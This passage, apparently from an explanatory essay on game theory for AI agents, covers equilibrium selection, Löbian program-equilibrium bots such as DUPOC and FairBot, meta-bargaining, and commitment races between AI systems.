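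FairBot carries a small risk because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. The deviation losses are 3 − 1.3 = 1.7 for cooperation and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for defection, so the products of the two developers' losses are 1.7² = 2.89 and 0.1² = 0.01. If the other developer will submit one of these two programs, FairBot is the better choice when the probability that they submit FairBot is above about 5.6%.

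This advantage shrinks as ε grows. The losses are 2 − 3ε for cooperation and ε for defection, which are equal at ε = 0.5. A developer might want a larger ε because the programs then finish running each other sooner. But at ε = 0.6 the products are 0.04 for cooperation and 0.36 for defection. Defection is then safer even though mutual cooperation still yields three times as much, so the developers again face a stag hunt.

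### Ties between equally good programs

The theory is less helpful when developers have to choose between cooperative programs. Two incompatible wordings of the copy-matching program, A and B, have the same payoff against themselves and the same product of 4, so neither criterion favors one over the other. Under a theory that ignores labels, each developer has to choose A or B with probability one half, which gives an average payoff of 2 instead of 3. Developers could break the tie by choosing the more salient name, but they would then be relying on a focal point.

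Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out that Harsanyi and Selten allowed for this problem. Their theory puts payoff dominance first, except where players cannot be sure of matching because the game is perfectly symmetric and has no commonly known labels.

Ties can also change which program the theory selects from a longer list. Suppose the list contains one wording of copy-matching and the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1. Each gets a payoff of 3 against itself, so payoff dominance doesn't favor either. A developer loses 2.1 by being the only one to switch away from copy-matching, and 1.7 by being the only one to switch away from FairBot. Copy-matching is therefore risk-dominant, because its squared loss is larger (4.41 compared with 2.89).

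Adding a second wording of copy-matching to the list reverses the result, even though the second wording is no better than the first. Each wording still beats FairBot, but the two tie with each other. In the procedure that van Damme describes, a compromise replaces the tied candidates, here an even mixture of the two wordings, and is compared with the candidates they had eliminated. The mixture's payoff is 2 and FairBot's is 3, so the theory now selects FairBot.

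That is a serious difficulty for developers, who can write endless variants of any program. Van Damme notes a related weakness, that duplicating a strategy can change the solution. Harsanyi and Selten assume that players occasionally choose an action by mistake and that all actions are equally likely mistakes, so listing an action twice makes it a more likely mistake. The calculation also needs a finite list of options, so developers would have to agree on a shortlist before they could use the theory to choose a program from it.

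### Outcomes that favor different parties

In the Scheduling Game of DiGiovanni and colleagues, a principal who unilaterally abandons an agreed slot loses everything it was worth to them. The products of the two principals' losses are 3 × 1 = 3 for slot 1, 1 × 3 = 3 for slot 2 and 1 × 1 = 1 for slot 3, so slots 1 and 2 tie. A hypothetical fourth slot worth 2 to each principal would beat both, with a product of 2 × 2 = 4.

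Without that fourth slot, the theory can't favor slot 1 or slot 2 without favoring one principal over the other. The compromise is an equilibrium in which each assistant picks its own principal's favorite slot three times out of four. They then meet only three times in eight, and each principal gets 0.75 on average. When the comparison starts again, slot 3 beats this mixture because it pays each principal 1. The procedure therefore selects slot 3, which wastes the most value.

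The products also connect the theory to bargaining. John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the outcome that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are what they get at the disagreement outcome, if they fail to coordinate. Van Damme reports that the wish to reproduce this property guided Harsanyi and Selten. If everyone gets 0 unless all choose the same option, their theory selects the option with the largest product of payoffs, provided there is only one.

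Multiplying the principals' payoffs avoids the need to compare one principal's payoffs with another's. Doubling all of principal 1's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the payoffs were added instead, the doubling could change the ranking. Developers who preferred another measure of the common good could rank the outcomes differently.

The two solutions sometimes give different divisions. Suppose two parties divide a dollar, and party 1 can get 16 cents elsewhere if they fail to agree. Nash's formula gives party 1 58 cents. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives party 1 the larger of one half and the square root of its outside option, measured in dollars, which comes to 50 cents. A company with a moderately good outside option would prefer Nash's formula.

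### When the better equilibrium is riskier

Giving priority to payoff dominance is the most disputed part of the 1988 theory. One defense is that players who could talk would agree on the better equilibrium, so they should choose it even when they can't. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking would not help. In the stag hunt above, a player who hunts hares gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 otherwise. Each player therefore wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever they plan to do themselves. A promise to hunt the stag carries no information because a player would make it either way.

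Harsanyi and Selten discussed this argument in their book and conceded that free communication might not be enough. They wrote that if payoff dominance is part of being rational, a theory has to build it in from the start.

Aumann's argument implies that a promise to submit the ε-grounded FairBot is less credible than a promise to submit copy-matching. A developer who plans to defect gets 1 against either copy-matching or another defector, so they gain nothing by falsely promising to submit copy-matching. Against FairBot with ε = 0.1, they get 1.3, which gives them a slight reason to encourage others to use it.

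In practice, communication often helps more than the argument suggests. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000) reports experiments in which play converged to the worse equilibrium without communication, but moved toward the better one when players could send non-binding messages. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested language models in a stag hunt. Agents from four model families never coordinated when they couldn't communicate. In another setting, which the paper calls a coalition, one-word messages raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%. The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which worked better than "together" or "cooperate" because it named the action. Neither result shows that a promise can be trusted when the other party has a strong reason to mislead.

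In 1995 Harsanyi himself proposed a revised theory that no longer compares equilibria by their payoffs. It looks for the least risky equilibrium by comparing all of them at once, whereas the earlier theory compared them in pairs.

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a different argument for risk dominance, using what economists now call global games, in which players observe the payoffs with a slight error. In van Damme's example, hunting the stag pays 4 or 0 as before, but hunting hares pays *x* if both players do it and *x* + 1 if only one does. The stag hunt above is the case *x* = 2. Here *x* can be anything from −1 to 4, and each player receives a private, nearly correct estimate of it before they choose.

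A player who is sure that *x* is above 3 will hunt hares whatever the other does, and a player who is sure that it is below 0 will hunt the stag. If a player's estimate is just under 3, the other player's may be above 3, in which case the other will certainly hunt hares. That risk makes hares the better choice at this estimate too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and the reverse reasoning, starting from 0, favors the stag at slightly higher ones. The two lines of reasoning meet at *x* = 1.5, where both options pay 2 on average if the other player is equally likely to choose either. At *x* = 2, both players hunt hares, even though they know almost exactly that the stag would pay them twice as much if both hunted it.

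Developers are in a similar position, since none knows exactly what cooperation is worth to the others. But Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) note in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that other forms of uncertainty about payoffs can lead to very different results.

### What people do when a mismatch is costly

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a larger version of the stag hunt. Each member of a group of 14 to 16 people chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's payoff in dollars was

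0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7, and $0.70 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any of the seven levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and payoff dominance selects 7.

Crawford reports that the groups went to the other extreme, with 72% of participants reaching the lowest effort within ten rounds. When they later played the same game again, 84% reached it within five. In between, the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never hurt a player. 84% then chose 7 immediately, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. The participants evidently understood the game and avoided high effort when it was risky.

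Group size mattered too. When the same two people played together repeatedly with the original payoffs, 90% reached the highest effort, 7, within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. Payoff dominance selects 7 in all these cases, so it can't explain the differences.

The version without a cost of effort resembles the choice between copy-matching and always defecting, where a participant loses nothing by trying to cooperate and failing. The original version is closer to a protocol in which every participant must invest or take a risk, and a single holdout spoils the result for everyone. The experiments suggest that developers should keep losses from failed cooperation small, since pointing out that everyone would gain may not be enough.

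Some players may not choose an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a two-player experiment in which only half of the participants chose the option belonging to such an equilibrium.

### Whether developers need the same theory

A selection theory coordinates players if they all accept it and each knows that the others do. Otherwise, two developers can calculate correctly and still choose different programs. When the choice is between FairBot with ε = 0.6 and "always defect", a developer who follows the 1988 theory submits FairBot because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff. One who relies on risk dominance alone submits "always defect". The first developer gets 0.4 on average and the second gets 2.8, so the second has little reason to change theories.

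The disagreements grow with more than two parties. Suppose each of *n* developers can either adopt a protocol that yields 1 if all adopt it and 0 otherwise, or decline and get a guaranteed payoff *x*. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several theories for games of this kind. For three of these theories, the table shows the value of *x* above which developers should decline.

| Number of developers | Product of deviation losses | Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Global games |
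|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The second and third columns differ because the simple product test is equivalent to Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance only in two-by-two games. For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten start from each player's uncertainty about which equilibrium the others will play, then adjust those expectations step by step until they form an equilibrium. Their full 1988 theory would recommend adopting the protocol for any *x* below 1, because it puts payoff dominance ahead of risk dominance. With three developers and *x* = 0.35, a developer who uses global games declines, and the other two get nothing if they adopt.

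Logic alone is unlikely to settle which theory is right. A theory is consistent if, when some players commit to their parts of a solution, the remaining parts are still a solution for everyone else. Van Damme describes a 1996 proof by Henk Norde and colleagues that if a consistent theory always gives an answer and has a lone player maximize their payoff, it must accept every Nash equilibrium. Any theory that selects just one must therefore give up at least one property that a reasonable developer might want to keep.

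Developers don't need a shared theory when their theories lead to the same choice. If two developers are choosing between defection and FairBot with ε = 0.1, both criteria favor FairBot, and even a developer who rejects both criteria should submit FairBot if there is a modest chance that the other will. They need closer agreement when they choose among several cooperative programs, or when those programs divide the gains differently.

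Two companies could also agree on a procedure and let software apply it. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) used an automatic procedure that selected the least risky of 128 equilibria in a game built for evaluating language models. The companies could run such a procedure separately and get the same answer, but only if they entered the same list of programs and the same payoffs.

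## The view that programs should accept several schemes

Focal points and payoff calculations help only if developers arrive at the same program. Developers could instead write programs that cooperate with several designs besides their own, so that fewer of their separate choices have to match. Oesterheld examined four programs that various researchers had designed with this aim and proved that every pair cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if their settings meet one condition.

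### Four programs and what they check

The four programs are DUPOC, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot. In this pseudocode, `other` is the partner's program and `DefectBot` is a program that always defects.

```
DUPOC(other):
    if there is a proof that other(DUPOC) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect

CIMCIC(other):
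    if there is a proof that
       "if CIMCIC(other) = Cooperate, then other(CIMCIC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect

PrudentBot(other), with threshold θ:
    if there is a proof that other(PrudentBot) = Cooperate
       and a proof that other(DefectBot) = Defect
           with probability at least θ:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect

ε-grounded FairBot(other):
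    with probability ε: return Cooperate
    otherwise: return other(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

CIMCIC has to prove only that the partner will cooperate if CIMCIC does, which is less than DUPOC has to prove. PrudentBot also checks how the partner plays against an unconditional defector. It therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, and scores 4 where DUPOC would cooperate and score 3. FairBot needs no proofs.

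No partner can exploit the three proof-based programs as long as their proof system proves only true statements. If DUPOC finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, the partner will. If CIMCIC finds its proof and cooperates, the "if" part of the statement it proved is true, so the partner must cooperate too.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, so a practical version of these programs has to stop after checking all proofs up to *k* characters long. Oesterheld mostly ignores this limit, though it matters for PrudentBot.

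### Why programs that wait for each other can cooperate

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Many people expect both to defect, because it seems that neither can go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% of them predicted defection.

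The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "the proof system can prove P" and ⊢ for "the proof system can prove that". The theorem is:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove the quoted claim for any statement P. A system that could do so would prove every statement, including the false ones.

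Let P be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself. If P has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication because it follows from DUPOC's code alone. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Oesterheld's proof for DUPOC and FairBot has the same structure. Let P now be "FairBot cooperates with DUPOC".

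1. If P has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates with FairBot, because that is what DUPOC's code does with such a proof.
2. If DUPOC cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with DUPOC. With probability ε it does so outright, and otherwise it copies DUPOC's cooperation.
3. Together, these steps show that if P has a proof, P is true. Both steps follow from the programs' code, so the system can prove this too.
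4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. DUPOC therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates, and so does FairBot.

FairBot's randomness doesn't matter because FairBot cooperates in either case. The proof for CIMCIC and FairBot doesn't need Löb's theorem, because step 2, with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC, is exactly the statement that CIMCIC looks for.

### When all four cooperate

Oesterheld's main theorem is that if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of the four programs cooperate and neither developer can gain by switching to another program. A developer who defects against FairBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. This exceeds the 3 from cooperation when ε is above 2/3.

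The condition on θ comes from PrudentBot's second check. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot rejects it if θ is higher than that. For example, suppose one developer sets ε = 0.1 and another sets θ = 0.95. FairBot defects against the defector only 90% of the time, so PrudentBot defects. FairBot cooperates outright one time in ten and otherwise copies the defection. The average payoffs are

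PrudentBot: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

FairBot: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Each program would have received 3 if PrudentBot's developer had chosen θ = 0.9 or FairBot's had chosen ε = 0.05. Both developers' actual settings looked reasonable on their own, and each program would have cooperated with copies of itself in testing.

PrudentBot's developer can avoid this without knowing anyone's ε. Any θ up to 1/3 satisfies the condition for every ε that the theorem allows, and with any θ above 0, PrudentBot still rejects a program that always cooperates. A low threshold also does not reduce PrudentBot's payoff against FairBot, since defecting against FairBot never yields more than 3 when ε is at most 2/3.

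A copy-matching program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, still rejects all four. Two programs cooperate reliably only if each accepts the other, so making the four more tolerant wouldn't help. Any of them that cooperated with the copy-matching program anyway would get a payoff of 0.

Even so, developers who choose separately lose much less when the programs are tolerant. Suppose two developers each pick at random from five programs, the four tolerant ones and one wording of the copy-matching program, with ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. The programs cooperate in 17 of the 25 combinations, and the average payoff is about 2.4. If all five programs cooperated only with their own copies, the average would be 1.4.

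### Matching texts and testing behavior

A developer could also make a copy-matching program more tolerant by giving it a list of acceptable texts. This works for programs that already exist, but two programs can't each contain the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other. Each would need to reconstruct the other's text indirectly, as a quine does with its own, and their developers would have to arrange this together.

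Upgrades cause more trouble. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a text-matching program in C++ will defect against its counterpart in Python. Even a bug fix produces a program that is on nobody else's list. If ten developers use such lists, one upgrade requires the other nine to update their lists, and each update changes the text of that developer's program too. Until the others update, the upgraded program cooperates with the nine old texts while they defect against it, so its developer gets 0 from each encounter instead of 3.

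DUPOC accepts an upgraded program without having to update a list, as long as the program still cooperates with DUPOC and the proof of this is still short enough for DUPOC to find. In this respect, a behavioral test serves the same purpose as a converter between technical standards, but it doesn't require a separate converter for each pair.

The proof has to be short enough because DUPOC rewards only what Critch and colleagues call *legible* cooperation. DUPOC defects against a partner whose code is too tangled to analyze, even if that partner would have cooperated. An upgrade that makes a program faster but harder to analyze may therefore lead DUPOC to stop cooperating with it, even though the program's behavior hasn't changed.

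### The risk of accepting too much

A program can combine several tests and cooperate if its partner passes any one of them. This makes a mismatch less likely, but the combined program is at least as easy to exploit as its weakest test, because a defector needs to pass only that one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies several programs with weaker tests. One, TitForTatBot, runs its partner against a program that always cooperates, then copies what the partner did. Another, OBot, cooperates only with programs that cooperate both with a program that always cooperates and with one that always defects. OBot passes TitForTatBot's test but defects against TitForTatBot.

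Suppose a developer combines the two tests, so the program cooperates if either DUPOC or TitForTatBot would accept the partner. Against OBot, DUPOC alone would defect and get 1. The combined program cooperates and gets 0, while OBot gets 4. The other developer now does better by submitting OBot than by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

Combining proof-based tests is safer. If DUPOC's test and CIMCIC's test each accept only partners that will cooperate with the combined program, accepting a partner that passes either test adds no risk. However, the developer has to apply both tests to the combined program, because a proof that the partner would cooperate with plain DUPOC doesn't show how it will treat a program with a different text.

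Combining tests can also make defection worthwhile when no single test would. Suppose a program uses three tests that involve chance and cooperates if the other program passes any of them. A defector passes each test with probability 0.4, independently of the others. With only one of these tests, the defector's average payoff is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. With all three, the defector passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, and its average payoff is about 3.35.

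### A property that many programs can share

Developers could avoid lists of programs and tests by agreeing on a property that a cooperative program should have. Critch proposed such a property, which he called G-fairness. Let *A* be a program with a proof budget of *k* characters, and let G be an increasing function that gives it extra room when its opponent's code is long. *A* is G-fair if the proof system can prove this:

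□ₖ₊G(length of the opponent's code) [the opponent cooperates with *A*] → *A* cooperates with the opponent

Here □ₙ means "has a proof of at most n characters". A G-fair program cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The definition doesn't restrict how the program finds the proof, what language its developer uses or what else it does.

Critch proved that any two G-fair programs cooperate if their budgets are large enough and G grows fast enough. His proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A limited budget can be enough because the proof of cooperation mostly needs to refer to the budget, which takes few characters even when the budget is large. For example, a budget of one million takes seven digits to write. As budgets grow, they eventually exceed the length of the proof.

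The criterion leaves out some sensible programs. PrudentBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against an unconditional cooperator even though it can easily prove that this opponent will cooperate. The copy-matching program isn't G-fair either. But a developer who wants to cooperate with G-fair programs needs to know only the criterion, not who else has adopted it.

The reasoning also applies to programs that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a variant of DUPOC that searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When two of these programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

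It is less clear whether the results apply to AI systems that don't reason by formal proof. Critch and colleagues argue that such a system must be able to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They expect systems with very general reasoning ability to have these capacities, but they don't test any such systems.

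### How long the proofs are

Critch's theorem guarantees cooperation when the budget *k* is above some threshold, but it doesn't give the threshold. A developer can test a program against its own copies, find that it cooperates, and still have set *k* too low for a partner with more complicated code.

The search is also extremely slow if a program does it naively. Critch and colleagues describe, for simplicity, a program that goes through every string of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, and real proofs are much longer.

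Critch and colleagues suggest storing the proof of mutual cooperation and checking it first. Two copies of DUPOC would then cooperate within a fraction of a second. But a stored proof is about particular code, so it may not work for a partner that someone else wrote. They describe this as a trade-off between flexibility in implementing the programs and speed in checking them, and they leave open how far two implementations could differ before the method fails. A developer who wants fast checks has a reason to write code similar to what others have written, which brings back some of the original coordination problem.

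Developers may also use different proof systems. Critch's theorem assumes a single system, so it doesn't directly cover two programs that use different ones. The argument can still work if both systems contain a common core, such as Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers), and the core can prove that both systems contain it. That would be enough for two versions of DUPOC to cooperate if their budgets were unlimited, but with limited budgets, a proof that is short in one system may be too long in the other.

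### Proving that a search has failed

Some programs cooperate only if they search for something and don't find it. A proof-based partner has a harder time accepting these programs because it has to prove that the search fails.

Duclaux and colleagues explain why proving that a search for a proof fails can take a longer proof than the search allows. Consider a program that looks for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the program defects. If a proof of at most *k* characters could always show that a search of this kind fails, such a proof could also show that this program defects. The program would then have found that proof, which is impossible.

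To accept DUPOC, PrudentBot has to prove that DUPOC defects against an unconditional defector, which means proving that DUPOC's search fails. Oesterheld's version does this in a stronger proof system, which adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. Duclaux and colleagues instead gave all the programs the same proof system and budget. Whether PrudentBot then cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC or even its own copy depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

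The problem is how long a proof must be to show that the system cannot prove a contradiction in *n* characters or fewer. Logicians know that the length must be at least *n* raised to some positive power, but not whether about *n* characters would be enough. If more are needed, PrudentBot and DUPOC both defect when they share a large budget. Oesterheld's theorem is therefore reliable for the idealized programs, but it doesn't guarantee that versions with equal budgets will all cooperate.

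A simple blacklist can cause the same difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects if it finds a proof that its partner's text is identical to one particular program's, and cooperates otherwise. DUPOC isn't on the blacklist, so the program always cooperates with it. But DUPOC may be unable to prove this within its budget, since it would have to show that the blacklist search fails. If it can't, DUPOC defects and gets 4, while its partner gets 0. A developer who adds a blacklist to deal with one bad partner could lose the cooperation of a good one.

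### Programs that do the opposite of what they seem to

Accepting several schemes also requires developers to know how the accepted programs will behave, which can be very hard to tell from the code. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of CUPOD with large budgets both defect, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC and never exploits anyone. If a proof exists that they will defect, they will find it and defect, and the limited-length version of Löb's theorem implies from this that such a proof does exist.

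Critch and colleagues apply these two results to human institutions. Two organizations may be cooperating only because neither knows enough about the other to predict defection. If they open their rules and records to each other, each may find reason to expect defection, and both then defect. The paper advises organizations that are about to become more transparent to first adopt the DUPOC-like policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. A signed statement predicting cooperation, along with inspection records that support it, could then be enough to start cooperation, even without a contract. The paper argues this by analogy and doesn't test it on real organizations.

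The 2022 paper left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but included a guess that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for their own proof system, at every budget. They designed the system to treat "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Making the same swap in DUPOC's code produces CUPOD. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet, and since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must be the one that defects. The argument doesn't work as it stands in a system without that symmetry.

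The same paper corrects an error about another program, DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its partner's defection. Critch and colleagues had stated, as an easy example, that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. If the condition "if DIMCID cooperates, its partner defects" were provable, DIMCID would defect. The "if" part would then be false, which makes the whole condition true in logic, whatever the partner does. The condition is therefore true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem implies that it is provable, so DIMCID defects.

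The table shows DUPOC's results against several partners when both programs have the same large budget, using the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

| Partner | DUPOC gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 3 |
| CIMCIC | 3 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 4 | 0 |
| DIMCID | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 or 1 (open problem) | 3 or 1 (open problem) |
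| Cooperate with all but one blacklisted program | 3 or 4 (open problem) | 3 or 0 (open problem) |

If specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, developers should be wary of accepting a scheme just because its description sounds cooperative. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check their proofs, and developers could do the same before adding a scheme to their list.

### Programs that run each other

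FairBot avoids these difficulties because it runs its partner instead of relying on proofs. This takes computing time, since the partner may run FairBot in turn. When two FairBots run each other, the chain of runs averages 1/ε in length, which is 10 when ε is 0.1 and 100 when ε is 0.01, and it never ends when ε is 0.

More players make this worse. If three programs each run both of the others, every run that doesn't cooperate outright starts two more. The expected number of runs is finite only if ε is above one half, so each program would cooperate with a defector more than half the time.

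*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* found that the original ε-grounded design doesn't work in general for three or more players and supports only some of the possible outcomes for two. The paper proposes a broader family of programs that run one another and proves a folk theorem for them when they all receive the same random numbers. Without shared randomness, programs of this kind can't support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can. Developers who prefer to run programs instead of comparing texts may therefore need to agree on a common source of random numbers.

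### Accepting more than one outcome

Accepting several schemes is fairly easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because there is one obvious cooperative outcome and a program only has to check whether its partner will cooperate. When several outcomes are acceptable, the programs also need compatible rules for choosing among them.

Critch and colleagues give an example with a third action, "encroach", which is even more tempting and harmful than defection. A sensible program would aim for mutual cooperation, settle for mutual defection if that fails, and encroach only as a last resort. They left open how to build such a program with limited proof searches. The program should turn to defection only after its search for a proof of cooperation has failed, so its partner has to reason about a failed search, which is difficult.

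Tolerance about outcomes can also put a principal at a disadvantage in a way that tolerance about schemes doesn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC gets 3 whether it cooperates with its own copy, CIMCIC or FairBot, so its developer doesn't mind which of them the other side submits. In the Scheduling Game, an assistant that accepts either slot 1 or slot 2 can leave its own principal with 1 and the other principal with 3 if the other assistant accepts only the slot its own principal prefers. An agent that adapts to its partner's idea of fairness has the same problem if the partner can choose an idea that favors itself. Each principal would like the other's program to be the flexible one, and writing more tolerant tests doesn't settle which of them should give way.

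## The view that the parties should bargain over the protocol

Two principals who want different outcomes can try to negotiate before their programs meet. In the Scheduling Game, principals who each expect the other's assistant to yield can both end up with nothing. With an agreement, they would not have to guess what the other's assistant will do, but they would first have to agree on how to negotiate.

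### Bargaining about how to bargain

Different negotiating procedures also favor different parties. Suppose the two principals are considering two procedures. Under procedure A, principal 1 makes one final offer, which principal 2 can accept or refuse. Principal 1 will offer slot 1, and principal 2 will accept because that is better than nothing. Under procedure B, principal 2 makes the offer and the meeting takes place in slot 2. If they can't agree on a procedure, they never negotiate.

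| | Principal 2 insists on A | Principal 2 insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 insists on A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Principal 1 insists on B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This is the Scheduling Game again, without slot 3. The principals could negotiate over the procedure, but they would need a procedure for that too, and that choice would have the same payoffs. This is true at every further level, so the regress ends only if the parties already share something they don't have to bargain over.

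### Letting rival formulas compete

The parties might share a method for combining rival proposals. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (Van Damme, 1986) studies a game with such a method. Each party names a bargaining solution, a formula that picks an outcome for any bargaining problem, and claims the payoff that its formula gives it. If the claims are incompatible, the parties discard every outcome that would give either of them more than it claimed, then apply their formulas to the remaining outcomes and claim again.

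For example, suppose that party 1 can get at most 4, party 2 can get at most 2, and their payoffs can add up to at most 4. Both get 0 if they disagree. Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the gains, gives each party 2. A rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, which comes to 2.67 for party 1 and 1.33 for party 2.

If party 1 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and party 2 names Nash's, party 1 claims 2.67 and party 2 claims 2, which they can't both get. After they discard payoffs above these claims, Nash's formula still picks 2 for each, because that outcome remains available and has the largest product. But party 1's maximum has fallen to 2.67, so its formula now gives it only 2.29. Its next claims are 2.13 and 2.06, and they keep falling toward 2. Party 1 therefore gains nothing by naming the formula that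 favors it. If both parties had named the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, party 2 would have got 1.33 and could have done better by naming Nash's.

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that the Nash solution is the only one that is an equilibrium in every such game. The parties may name only solutions that waste nothing, ignore the units of payoff, treat identical parties alike and never hurt a party when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Trockel (2002) later obtained a similar result in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* for a game that allows every bargaining solution and any number of parties.

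But the result depends on the method for combining claims. If the parties instead toss a coin between the two proposed outcomes, party 1 in the example gets 2.33 on average by naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and only 2 by naming Nash's. Party 1 would prefer the coin and party 2 would prefer repeated claims, so they would again be bargaining over a procedure. Economists have proposed several methods. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's method can lead to a wasteful outcome and proposed a modified version, while *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* criticizes both van Damme's method and a rival by Chun.

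Meta-bargaining could therefore work for developers if a marketplace or regulator imposed one method on all of them. Without such an authority, two companies would have to choose the method themselves. They would also need to know each other's payoffs, and each has a reason to misstate its own.

Another way to end the regress would be to find a rule that selects itself. In 2000, Semih Koray asked whether a group that uses a rule to choose among rules, ranking each by the outcome it would produce, will always choose the rule it is already using. He proved that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorship always selects itself. In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proposed a weaker test for voting rules, which a rule passes if no replacement could win a vote held under it. Some groups have no voting rule that passes even this test.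 Two parties can pass it by requiring unanimity, since neither can then be outvoted on changing the rule, but unanimity doesn't help them choose between slot 1 and slot 2.

### The incentive to commit first

The regress also ends if one party commits itself before the other has chosen. Suppose principal 1 publishes "always slot 1" and can't withdraw it. Principal 2 then gets 1 by accepting slot 1 and 0 otherwise, so it accepts, and principal 1 gets 3. Principal 2 would like to do the same with slot 2, so both have a reason to commit first.

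Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this incentive can have disastrous results. He was concerned with agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone deliberately made its options poor. It will give way to a commitment it sees in time, which rewards others for committing early. But an agent that commits very early has had little time to consider what others are doing.

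The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands and together claim 120%. Program games have the same problem, because the programs "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" are already fixed when they read each other.

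A head start therefore helps only if the slower party sees the commitment in time and is willing to give way. Developers working independently can't count on either. They could adopt a waiting period during which anyone may withdraw a commitment, but they would first have to agree on it.

A more optimistic forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argued that an agent can resist pressure by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

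### Improving on an outcome that nobody can predict

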